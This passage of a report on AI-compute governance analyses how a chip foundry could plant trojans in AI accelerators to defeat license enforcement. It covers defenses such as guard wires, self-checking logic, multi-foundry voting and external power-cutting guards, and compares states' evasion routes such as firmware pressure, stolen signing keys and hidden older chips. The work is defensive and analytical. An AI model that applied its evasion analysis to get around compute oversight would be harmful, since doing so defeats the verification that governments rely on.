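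Inspectors who can take dopant-sensitive images of only a small area should start with the random-number generator, because a dopant trojan there can pass the tests even though it is always active.

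## Designs that require less trust in the foundry

Inspectors see a chip only after the foundry has had a chance to alter it. A designer can act earlier, either by making the die harder to alter undetected or by moving the license decision to hardware from another manufacturer. Most measurements so far are of the first approach, although the second probably gives stronger protection.

### Leaving little room in the layout

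Trippel and colleagues wrote software that measures how hard it is to add a trojan to a chip layout. It finds all the free space, calculates how much of each important wire is covered by other parts of the chip, and measures the distance from the free space to the exposed stretches of wire. The coverage score is (2*s* + *a*)/3, where *s* is the covered share of the wire's four sides within its own layer and *a* is the covered share of its top and bottom. A wire with 90 percent of those four sides and 60 percent of its top and bottom covered scores 80 percent.

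The team ran the software on more than 60 layouts of a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit, all in 45-nanometer technology, and counted the ways to fit published trojans into them. The analog A2 trojan takes up 20 placement sites, the small slots in which design software puts cells. Its digital equivalent takes up 1,444, and a trojan that leaks an encryption key 2,553. Removing the large gaps can therefore stop the bigger trojans while doing almost nothing against A2.

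The cheapest defense is to pack the cells more tightly. Raising the processor's target density from 50 to 90 percent left fewer large gaps, but even the densest layouts had some. At 90 percent, the designer may also struggle to make the chip fast enough, because the software has no space to enlarge cells or add extra ones on slow wires.

Designers can also replace the ordinary filler, which a foundry can safely remove, with working cells that testers can check. Since filling every gap would crowd out the wiring, the latest version that Trippel and colleagues tested filled the space nearest the important wires first. This reduced the number of ways to add a trojan but did not eliminate them. A foundry needs only one, and even the effective defenses left tens to thousands across all the layouts.

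### Guarding the important wires

*T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) protects the wires instead of the empty space. It surrounds each important wire on every side with guard wires that carry no signal. A foundry can still add any number of cells, but it can't connect them to the important wire without disturbing a guard wire.

They tried this on the layout of an open-source system chip, again in 45-nanometer technology. The guard wires covered the entire surface of the chosen wires and of the wires that feed them through up to two layers of logic gates, which left nowhere to attach even A2. Power use and timing changed by less than 1 percent. The extra wiring was also under 1 percent where few wires needed protection, but it was higher in the encryption circuit, where the team guarded more than 1,000 wires.

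A foundry could try to delete a guard wire, move it or bend a short stretch of it out of the way. Testers can detect a deletion by checking whether current still flows from end to end, and a move by measuring interference between neighboring wires. A small bend passes both tests, so Trippel and colleagues propose sending a very short pulse down the guard wire and timing the echo. A pulse takes *L*√*k*/*c* seconds to travel the length *L* of the wire, where *c* is the speed of light and *k* describes how much the surrounding insulator slows the pulse. On the lowest layers, the smallest useful bend adds 0.28 micrometers to the wire and about 1.8 femtoseconds to the travel time (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond). The best instruments they cite have an error of 2.6 femtoseconds, so testers would have to repeat the measurement. In simulation, 14 repeats were enough for 95 percent confidence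 and 24 for 99 percent.

Nobody has tested this on a chip with guard wires, and the margin for error is small. The simulated wires were 100 micrometers long, so the smallest bend lengthens them by 0.28 percent. An error of about 0.56 percent in the assumed value of *k* would change the echo as much as that bend does. Testers could correct for this by timing another wire of known length, but the foundry would also make that wire.

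The bigger weakness is that both the layout study and the guard wires depend on the foundry only adding circuits. Swapping look-alike cells, as Dorschel and colleagues did, or changing the dopants in the gate that drives a guarded wire would leave the guard wires untouched. Guard wires do not rule out a foundry combining such a change with a trigger elsewhere on the chip.

### Logic that checks itself

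In *TPAD*, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) assume the foundry can do much more than add circuits. Their chip is meant to detect any change that produces a wrong digital value, including altered dopants and transistors made to wear out early.

One design places a circuit next to each block of logic to predict a few check bits from the block's inputs. Each check bit records whether an odd or even number of certain output bits are 1. A checker calculates the same check bits from the block's actual output and raises an alarm if the two sets differ. Engineers have long used such checks to catch accidental faults, but a foundry that knew which output bits each check bit covered could flip two of those bits and leave the check bit unchanged.

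Wu and colleagues therefore choose the covered bits at random and hide the choice. The checking circuits contain switches, set after manufacture, that connect pairs of wires either straight or crossed. Sixty-four switches behind each check bit allow 2⁶⁴ settings. A foundry that could guess each switch correctly 95 percent of the time would get all 64 right only about 4 percent of the time.

With *r* check bits, a change to many output bits escapes detection about once in 2ʳ attempts. A single-bit change is always detected, because every output bit is in at least one check. This suits license enforcement, where the payload may only need to hold one bit at 1.

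| Design | Extra area | Extra power | Errors in the logic detected | Basis for the detection figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, 3 check bits | 114% | 34% | 87.5% | Simulation |
| Processor, 8 check bits | 157–165% | 60–61% | 99.6% | Simulation |
| Data compressor | 27% | 9% | 99.998% | 65-nanometer test chip |
| Signal-processing circuit | 7.4% | 7% | 99% | Simulation |

The compressor and the signal-processing circuit need less overhead to protect because they can be checked in simpler ways. For example, a circuit can check a compressor by decompressing its output and comparing the result with the original. The detection rates come from tests that flipped or forced bits inside the designs, mostly at random. They measure how well the codes catch those errors, but they don't show how often a real attacker would fail, because a foundry would choose its target.

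Only the license circuits need this protection, so the whole accelerator would not have to double in size. Even an overhead of 165 percent on Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would add less than 1 percent to the area of an H100's die.

A dishonest foundry could still leak a key through the chip's power use. Such a leak changes no digital value, and Wu and colleagues do not aim to prevent it. If the people who set the switches work at a packaging plant under the same government as the foundry, that government can learn the code. The foundry could also tamper with the wire that carries the decision from the last checker to the shut-off.

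An alarm also doesn't stop anything. Wu and colleagues make the all-clear signal follow a changing sequence, programmed after manufacture, to keep the foundry from fixing the alarm at "no error". A separate monitor compares the signal with the expected sequence, and they suggest having a trusted foundry make this monitor with older technology. Like Hou and colleagues' monitor, it would have to report to someone other than the owner. Yang and colleagues similarly thought the best way to detect A2 would be to verify the chip's digital behavior while it runs.

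### Splitting manufacture between two plants

In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted plant adds the rest. The advanced foundry never sees the complete circuit, so it has more trouble working out which cells matter.

Yang and colleagues doubted that this would stop A2. Their trojan changes a stored bit, and the usual split moves only wires to the trusted plant, so the untrusted foundry still makes the cell that stores the bit. The foundry may also be able to infer the missing connections, because layout software follows known rules, such as putting connected cells close together. Yang and colleagues cite research that used those rules to recover up to 96 percent of the hidden connections. Designers could move some storage cells to the trusted plant as well, but that would make an already very expensive defense even more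 expensive.

Splitting the chip just above the transistors, at the lowest metal layer, would hide much more, but the trusted plant would then have to make the finest wires on the chip and align them with an enormous number of connections. Yang and colleagues considered this approach potentially effective, but in 2016 they knew of no manufactured chip that showed it could work. Wu and colleagues' compressor was split-manufactured, but they used it to test their error checks, not whether a foundry could reconstruct the wiring.

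To do this for a current accelerator, a plant would need much of a leading foundry's equipment, and a government that had such a plant might prefer to make the whole chip there. Several governments would also have to agree on which plant to trust. National trusted-foundry programs don't solve this problem, because each serves one country. Split manufacturing therefore looks more useful for slowing an attacker who doesn't know the design than for reassuring rivals who all know it.

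### Chips from several foundries

A license check does not need advanced transistors. Smart cards verify digital signatures with technology that plants in many countries can provide, so a designer could buy license-checking chips from several foundries and require the chips' results to match.

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to chips that hold secret keys. Its system, Myst, uses threshold cryptography, in which several chips each hold a share of a key and work together to sign or decrypt a message. No chip ever has the whole key, so a backdoor in one chip can't reveal it. Myst added less than 1 percent to the computation for both signing and decryption. If each chip has an independent chance *p* of containing a backdoor, the chance that all *k* chips do is *p*ᵏ, which explains why Mavroudis and colleagues found that tolerance of backdoors grows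 exponentially with the number of chips.

The same approach protects random numbers. Each chip generates its own number and commits to it before receiving the others' numbers, and the system then combines them. As long as one chip is free of trojans, nobody can predict the result, even if every other chip has a weakened generator like the one Becker and colleagues designed.

An issuer could use such a system to protect its signing key. On the accelerator's side, three small chips from different foundries could each check the license and vote on whether the accelerator may run. Each foundry would then control only one of the circuits that count signatures. Requiring more parties to sign fails when a single circuit does the counting, because an altered circuit can accept a license regardless of how many parties signed it.

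Suppose each of the three foundries has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are compromised is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three are is 0.1³ = 0.001. Under a two-out-of-three rule, a hostile state therefore has a 0.028 chance of controlling the vote, compared with 0.1 if a single foundry made the only checker. The table covers other rules, assuming that compromised foundries work together and can also plant a hidden shutdown.

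| Approvals the accelerator needs | Chance that it can run without a license | Chance that hostile foundries can stop it despite a valid license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three approvals is best against cheating, but it gives each foundry a veto over everybody's chips.

These figures assume that the foundries are compromised independently. Suppose each one still has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, but half of that risk comes from a single cause that would compromise all three at once. The chance that at least two are compromised then rises from 2.8 percent to about 5.8 percent. If the foundries are always compromised together, the chance is 10 percent and the extra chips add no protection. Adding foundries reduces only the independent part of the risk, so with a 5 percent common cause, even a hundred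 foundries could not bring the total below 5 percent.

Chips from all three foundries could easily share a flaw, because the foundries might all use the same faulty license-checking code or the same altered library of cells. The flaw can also be accidental. In 2017 researchers disclosed that smart cards and other security chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys since as early as 2012. Anyone who had split a secret across several of those chips would have had the same weakness in each one.

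Packaging can also undo the separation. A plant that mounts all three checkers next to the accelerator can interfere with the wires that carry their votes, and if it also runs the final tests, it may be able to copy their keys. For the checkers to stay independent, different parties would have to test them and somebody would have to verify the assembled product.

### Slow trusted chips and fast untrusted ones

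Trusted plants may be able to make only slow chips. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016), in slides for a talk on *Verifiable ASICs*, estimate that using an old plant could mean a hundred-million-fold loss, counting speed, chip area and energy together. The paper behind the talk, by Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2015), proposes that an advanced, untrusted chip do the work and produce a proof that the answer is right. A chip from a trusted plant then checks the proof. This is worthwhile only if the two chips together are more efficient than a trusted chip doing all the work. The team's system, Zebra, met that condition for what *Verifiable ASICs* calls "a class of real computations".

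Checking a matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the work in AI, can take far less computation than repeating it. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns the answer *C*. Repeating the multiplication takes about 2*n*³ operations. The trusted chip can instead choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and check whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes about 6*n*² operations. If *C* is wrong, this check misses the error at most half the time, so 20 independent checks all miss it with a probability of at most about one in a million. When *n* is 10,000, the 20 checks take about 1/167 of the work of repeating the multiplication.

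Accelerators round their results, so the checker would have to accept small differences. Wu and colleagues faced the same problem with their signal-processing circuit and let the designer set a tolerance. Proofs for more general computations also require far more work. In systems from around 2017, producing one took roughly ten million times as much work as the computation itself.

Verifiable computation would not reveal a license bypass, even if its proofs took little computing power, because an unlicensed accelerator can still do its arithmetic correctly. It is better suited to catching sabotage, such as multiply-and-add circuits that wear out early. It could also support a government's claim about which computation its chips performed, but proving that they did one job correctly does not show that they did no other work.

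### Guard hardware outside the accelerator

If the accelerator can't be trusted, a separate device can monitor it. Baker and colleagues compare relying on security features inside AI chips with using external network taps or analog sensors, such as power meters. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange so that inspectors can look for discrepancies with the declared work.

Their case for outside hardware is partly practical. States could fit some versions to chips already in use, whereas relying on built-in features might mean replacing insecure chips. Engineers can also put security first when designing the outside device, and every party to the agreement can examine it, while an accelerator's designer has to put speed and cost first and wants to keep the design confidential. A network tap or power meter is also much simpler than an accelerator, so older plants in several countries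 could probably make it.

However, Baker and colleagues think built-in features would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing and might leave the smallest margin of error. A network tap records only the traffic between chips, and nobody yet has a reliable way to show from this traffic that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else. Power readings reveal even less about what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues would therefore also have a small, physically secured cluster repeat parts of the declared work.

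Baker and colleagues see these approaches as largely independent layers, each able to provide evidence if another fails. The same reasoning supports using three foundries, and the same caution applies, because a single cause could defeat several layers at once. A state that could plant a trojan in the accelerator, for example, might also control the building where the sensors are. Baker and colleagues expect that both on-chip and off-chip methods could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

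Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put the guard much closer to the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a sealed enclosure that protects the accelerator and a guard processor, which checks the rules, from the owner. The proposal focuses on a version called an interlock, in which the guard processor has direct access to the accelerator's incoming and outgoing data paths. This lets it observe more than a tap on the data center's network can, and hold data back. The approach requires redesigning the hardware around the chip.

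### Something still has to stop the accelerator

Guard chips that enforce a license need control over something the accelerator can't do without, such as power or its connection to other chips. If they instead send the accelerator a signal to stop, a circuit inside the accelerator has to act on it, and the foundry may have altered that circuit. Enforcement could then fail even if three guard chips without trojans all detect that the license has expired.

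Cutting a chip's power stops it regardless of what is on the die. An H100 uses about 700 watts at full load. Its transistors need roughly one volt, at which 700 watts requires hundreds of amps, so a designer would put the power switch earlier in the supply, where the voltage is higher. At 48 volts, the same power requires about 15 amps.

A majority vote among guard chips can be built into the power wiring, so that no single chip counts the votes and a foundry can't change the result by altering the counter. Suppose guard chips A, B and C each control two power switches. Three parallel supply lines run to the accelerator, each through two switches. The first line's switches are controlled by A and B, the second's by B and C, and the third's by A and C. Current reaches the accelerator only if at least two guards keep their switches closed.

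Cutting the network is a milder measure that leaves some uses possible. Training a large model across thousands of chips would soon stall, because the chips must exchange data constantly. But an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with almost 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, and it could keep running that model on its own. Eight H100s in one server could run a much larger model if the guard did not control the links inside the server. These remaining uses might be acceptable under an agreement that limits only the large-scale use that Baker and colleagues are concerned with.

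| How the accelerator stops | What a trojan in the accelerator can do | What the owner must do to get around it | What can still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator obeys its own license check | Ignore the check | Fire the trigger | Everything |
| Outside guards cut the network | Nothing, unless the chip has another connection | Fit cables that avoid the guards | Work that fits on one chip or server |
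| Outside guards cut the power | Nothing | Connect power around the switches | Nothing |

Unlike the circuits on the die, the outside switches are exposed to the owner, who could bypass them with a cable and no help from the foundry. The guards therefore need a sealed enclosure that at least shows when someone has opened it. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that engineers still have to develop. Since a seal only leaves evidence, it deters only a state that wants to cheat secretly.

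Power switches also make abuse easier. Whoever controls two of the three guards can immediately shut down a licensed data center, and the owner loses any work since the last saved copy. A warning period would reduce the damage but would let an unlicensed cluster run a little longer.

A designer can add the outside switches and also keep the license check on the die. The foundry's help would then no longer be enough. A state would have to plant a working trojan during manufacture and later open every server to wire power around the switches. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with eight to a server, inspectors would have 1,250 servers to check for signs of tampering.

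## Whether a state would choose this route, and what inspections could change

A government that wants to run AI accelerators without permission will compare a trojan with every other way to get the same computing power, since a failure in any part of the licensing scheme would serve its purpose. Most of the other ways are quicker.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Because a foundry has to alter a chip before or during production, the state would take the risk years before it got most of the benefit, and perhaps before it knew whether it would need the trojan.

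### Comparing the routes

Nobody has published measurements for most of these options, so the table gives rough judgments.

| Route | Lead time | People who must know | Scale | Deniability | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a trojan at the foundry | Years, including the wait until the chips are in use | A few insiders, or a dozen or more under a government order | Every chip from the altered masks | High until someone opens a chip; the state can then blame a rogue employee | Very high for the agreement and the foundry's business |
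| Make unrestricted chips at home | Months with a suitable plant, many years without | Probably hundreds, if the output is secret | Whatever the plant can produce | Low | Low if the state does it openly, high if a treaty forbids it |
| Divert finished chips | Months | Dozens of buyers and brokers | Possibly hundreds of thousands | Fair; the state can blame smugglers | Moderate |
| Press the vendor to sign permissive firmware | Days to weeks | A few managers and engineers | Every chip that accepts the update | Low, because the file has the vendor's signature | High for the vendor |
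| Obtain license-signing keys | Unpredictable | A few | Every chip that accepts those keys | High, because the licenses look genuine | High, though new keys may limit the damage |
| Tamper after delivery | Months | A laboratory team and some technicians | One chip at a time, or all of them if the design has a flaw | Low if inspectors find opened servers | Moderate to high |
| Use older chips without licensing | None | The owner's staff | Millions today | High if nobody has registered the chips | Low unless a treaty covers them |

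At first, a state's simplest choice is to use chips made before licensing began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. A state that quietly set aside 100,000 of the 20.2 million chips, about half a percent, would have no license check to bypass. This advantage shrinks as newer chips arrive. If, hypothetically, the world's computing power doubled every year, chips that predate the scheme would provide only a sixteenth of it after four years.

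Diverting licensed chips achieves little by itself, because they slow down when their allowance runs out, wherever they are. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently hide a plant large and complex enough to make frontier AI chips. A state could try to make unregistered chips in a plant that inspectors know about, but it would also have to hide the wafers, memory and packaging.

Firmware is much faster to change than silicon. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer could abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates. If part of the license check is in firmware, one update could remove the license requirement from every chip that accepts it, including chips already in use. Only a government with power over the vendor could use this method. Petrie's security blocks would prevent it because they check licenses with fixed circuits and public keys built into the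 chip. However, the issuer cannot replace those keys, so if a state stole enough signing keys, the licenses it forged could work for as long as the chips did.

Tampering after delivery is attractive because hardware security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. If license enforcement is no more secure than these technologies, an owner may well find a usable flaw without a foundry's help.

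The long wait also makes a trojan harder to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about an operation has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. If 15 people know about a trojan for five years, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47 percent. If only three people know over the same five years, the chance is 86 percent. For a firmware change that five people must keep secret for one year, it is 95 percent.

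A trojan becomes attractive mainly when the rest of the licensing scheme works well. If inspectors have registered the older chips, the keys are safe, and the accelerators resist tampering by their owners, the foundry may be one of the few weak points left.

### A rival under a treaty

Suppose two rival blocs agree to limit AI training, and each makes its own licensed accelerators. A bloc that wanted to cheat in the first few years would probably do better with hidden older chips than with trojans. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite surveillance reliably finds data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

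A state would find it harder to hide older chips if a treaty covered them too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power off AI hardware if nobody could adequately verify its use. Inspectors or approved devices would continually confirm that it stayed off. Under such a treaty, most of the computing power a state could still misuse might be in its licensed clusters.

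Activating a trojan while the treaty was in force would still be risky, because power readings could reveal the unlicensed work. The trojan would be more useful as insurance against the treaty's collapse. Until then, the state could obey the limits, renew its licenses on time and leave the trojan inactive, so monitoring would find nothing unusual in its clusters. If the treaty collapsed and the other parties stopped signing licenses, the state could activate the trojan to keep its chips running while a law-abiding rival's chips slowed down.

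In this case, concealment could justify years of delay. The trojan has to stay secret only until the state leaves the treaty, and exposure after that would do the state much less harm. The state could instead wait until it left, then open its servers and edit the chips without worrying about inspectors. That would be the better plan if the license check were a single accessible circuit, but if it were thousands of blocks spread across each die, editing the chips one by one would probably take too long.

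Only some rivals could plant trojans at fabrication. China has influence over SMIC, which makes Huawei's accelerators, but China would need insiders in another jurisdiction to alter the chips that Nvidia orders from TSMC.

### An ally that hosts a plant

Taiwan and South Korea have much better access to advanced chip production than most rivals, but less reason to abuse it. An ally might still fear that the license issuers would one day cut off its data centers, or it might want a hidden way to stop other countries' chips.

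These fears are reasonable. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shut-offs is political, because they create leverage that many states will find unacceptable. The obvious remedy is to require several governments to approve each license, but Ansari rates a similar idea, joint approval of training runs, as speculative. Joint approval has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signer doesn't respond.

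But an ally can deal with these fears openly. Before its factories make any licensed chips, it can demand a place among the signers, a long minimum allowance or an exemption for some of its own data centers. Its bargaining power is greatest then, because the scheme depends on those factories. It can also keep a reserve of older chips. If it wants leverage over other countries, it can threaten to delay exports, which requires no secret circuit and is easy to reverse.

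Exposure would harm an ally more than almost any other state. Taiwan, for example, could lose the foundry customers on whom much of its economy depends and the trust of the United States, its main arms supplier. Planting a trojan would make sense only if the government expected its partners to abandon it and had failed to get protection in any other way.

### A government faction at home

A security service or a head of government might want to use a national AI cluster after a court, a legislature or foreign signers had refused permission. Such a faction would probably have little time and few people it trusted. Altered chips would take months to arrive at the earliest, and the faction might have no power over a foreign foundry.

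Pressing a domestic vendor to sign new firmware, or pressing the people who hold the license keys, would be much faster than planting a trojan. The faction could present either demand as an emergency order. It would also need deniability less than a treaty violator would, because if it succeeded, it might control the officials who would investigate.

A trojan could still help the faction if someone else had planted it. For example, an intelligence agency might have altered a popular accelerator years earlier to gain an advantage abroad, and the country's own data centers might use the same chips. The faction would then need only the few people who know the trigger. A government that plants a trojan for use against rivals could weaken the checks on its own successors.

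Plant inspections would do little to stop a faction that uses firmware or keys. Designers could require several parties to approve firmware updates, as with licenses, but some of those parties would have to be outside the faction's control.

### Inspectors in the plant

Koopmanschap and Barten find that treaty proposals focus more on how owners use monitored chips than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Of the eight proposals they compare, six would track chip production, but only three, including Scher and Thiergart's, include inspections of fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart suggest first locating chips, for example by monitoring fabrication plants, and then watching them with security cameras or on-chip mechanisms. The on-chip approach also requires that manufactured chips contain the right mechanisms and resist tampering.

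*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) borrows other practices from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would check chip inventories, look for tampering, install cameras and verify design information at data centers and chip storage sites. The paper tentatively concludes that this system would be highly reliable, but mainly for verifying how many chips each party has and where they are.

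Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed plan for production. They suggest locking the plant's machines so that they make only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorizes a change. Each major bloc would have someone on site at all times, and staff would undergo background checks. Chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging to randomly assigned test sites run by someone other than the manufacturer. Inspectors would examine a small sample more closely and image some of those chips. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat the whole system and receive rewards if they succeeded.

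Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version would probably mean production is no longer the weakest link. Their argument partly assumes that an attacker alters only certain batches and must then steer them past the random assignments. If the trojan is in the normal masks, it is in every batch, and the main protection comes from the locked machines and the imaging.

For the lock to work, inspectors must be able to recognize the approved design. They could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the mask data, a short number that changes if anyone edits the file. They could also image the masks and seal them between uses. Imaging does not destroy a mask, and the features on it are usually about four times as large as those it prints. Inspectors would still have to decide which differences from the designer's layout were legitimate, and they could miss a change in a processing step that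 does not depend on the masks.

Aarne and Petrie aim these measures particularly at guard processors, which a plant could make to the same design for years. Accelerators would be harder to control this way, because a leading foundry uses the same machines for hundreds of customers and often changes designs.

Ansari argues that a treaty should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than expect any chip to be completely tamper-proof. Seals reveal tampering that happens after delivery, but a foundry trojan is already in the chip when inspectors seal it. Inspectors stationed at the foundry could still deter a state, because it would have to deceive or recruit them as well as the foundry's staff.

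### Specimens, layouts and trade secrets

Neither the foundry, its host government, nor an owner who may want the trojan should choose which chips inspectors open. If a rival chose them alone, the host could accuse it of bias. The parties could choose wafers by combining sealed random numbers, one from each party, as the chips in the Myst system do. The draw is fair if at least one party picks its number at random and nobody can withdraw after seeing the others' numbers. Inspectors could then take two neighboring dies from each chosen wafer and send one to each bloc's laboratory.

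Both laboratories would need the original layout. The file should come from the chip's designer because the foundry, which also has a copy, is under suspicion. To stop the designer from later editing the file to match an altered chip, an international body could hold a fingerprint of the file taken before production. The fingerprint would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the design, so Baker and colleagues say that if the designer is untrusted too, inspectors must also check the design itself for backdoors.

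The layout is among the designer's most valuable secrets, and images of the chip could also reveal the foundry's methods. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the parts that matter, using a designer and foundry that the inspectors already trust, or disclosing the design through technology that keeps it confidential. The last option works only if both sides have other reasons to trust the computer that handles the file. Disclosure may harm companies less than they fear, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips.

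Inspectors could limit disclosure to the license circuits and their connections. They would need to check the connections because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an open-source security component could be a decoy that does not control the rest of the chip.

Another way to protect secrets is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) describes a method for proving that a secret circuit does exactly what a public specification requires. The other side learns the size of the proof and the number of gates, but not how the gates connect. This could reassure inspectors about a license circuit's logical design, but they would still need images to check that the foundry manufactured that design.

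If inspectors found a trojan, no update could remove it. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They suggest the parties could stop using the vulnerable hardware, revoke its keys or switch to other forms of verification. A government that owned many of the vulnerable chips might find it cheaper to dispute the evidence.

### National trusted foundries

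The US military has tried to reduce its dependence on suspect plants by accrediting suppliers. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits companies for design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing, according to its *Trusted Supplier Program*. These suppliers must maintain a chain of custody and prevent tampering.

The Pentagon must use accredited suppliers for chips made specifically for a military purpose in relevant military systems. A participant in a National Academies workshop noted that the policy did not address commercial off-the-shelf parts, which include most AI accelerators.

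Accredited plants may also lack the technology to make current accelerators. GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, has Category 1A accreditation, according to Semiconductor Digest, but its processes are several generations behind those used for them. A separate Pentagon program gives defense contractors access to Intel's leading-edge 18A process and advanced packaging.

The Pentagon expects to buy some of its chips from ordinary commercial plants. William LaPlante, then its acquisition chief, called access to the commercial supply chain "absolutely essential" in the U.S. Air Force's *DoD releases findings from independent panel review of Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. The panel's 27 experts found that accreditation can reduce the risks in that supply chain, and so can quantifiable assurance, a newer approach that relies more on technical evidence about the chips and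 how companies make them. The Potomac Institute (2024) also warns that American fabrication alone will not keep chips free of malicious inserts.

None of this would reassure a rival. DMEA describes trust as confidence that comes from assessing the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip. Pentagon vetting of a plant's staff might reassure an American buyer, but a Chinese inspector would worry that the staff might follow a Pentagon order. American inspectors would have the same worry about a Chinese program. Technical evidence could be more persuasive, but only if the rival could choose which chips to examine and compare them with a reliable layout.

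### What old processors can and cannot offer

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem with untrusted electronics. Inspectors can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so they need a device that shows only whether the object passes. The host wants to be sure the device leaks nothing, while the inspectors want to be sure the host has not rigged it to accept a fake.

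Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that after thirty years of research no such device had satisfied both sides. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors. It has too little computing power to hide much, and its makers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a use that nobody had imagined. Others had already worked out its complete circuit from photographs.

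The prototype used an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s and took two to three minutes per measurement. It clearly distinguished a cobalt-60 reference source from one with a little caesium-137 added, in tests with 150 measurements of each. Kütt and Glaser still planned to look for ways to confirm that a particular 6502 matched the known circuit or was as old as it seemed.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device without processors. It uses about 500 separate components large enough for inspectors to X-ray or test one by one, and only 15 of them handle the raw signals that might reveal secrets. The researchers say current inspection methods cannot rule out hidden logic among millions of transistors. They acknowledge that someone could still supply a malicious component for their simpler device,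 and they leave rules about where parts come from to treaty negotiators.

This solution does not work for the accelerator itself. An H100 needs all its transistors to do its job, and it has about as many as 19 million 6502s. Using an older accelerator does not help either, because those made before licensing have no license check, and a foundry that makes a licensed one may know exactly what the check is for.

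In warhead verification, inspectors can also get a trusted reference by picking a deployed weapon at random, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its own defense. This would not work for chips, because a country could safely fill its own data centers with altered ones, which work normally until someone activates the trigger.

Old processors might still be useful in guard hardware outside the accelerator. A guard that receives one license a day could spend an hour checking the signatures, so even a 6502 might be fast enough, although neither warhead project tested this. With eight accelerators and three guards per server, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need 3,750 guard processors. The 6502 is still in production, but new ones would lack the protection of age, so inspectors would have to find old ones and verify when they were made.
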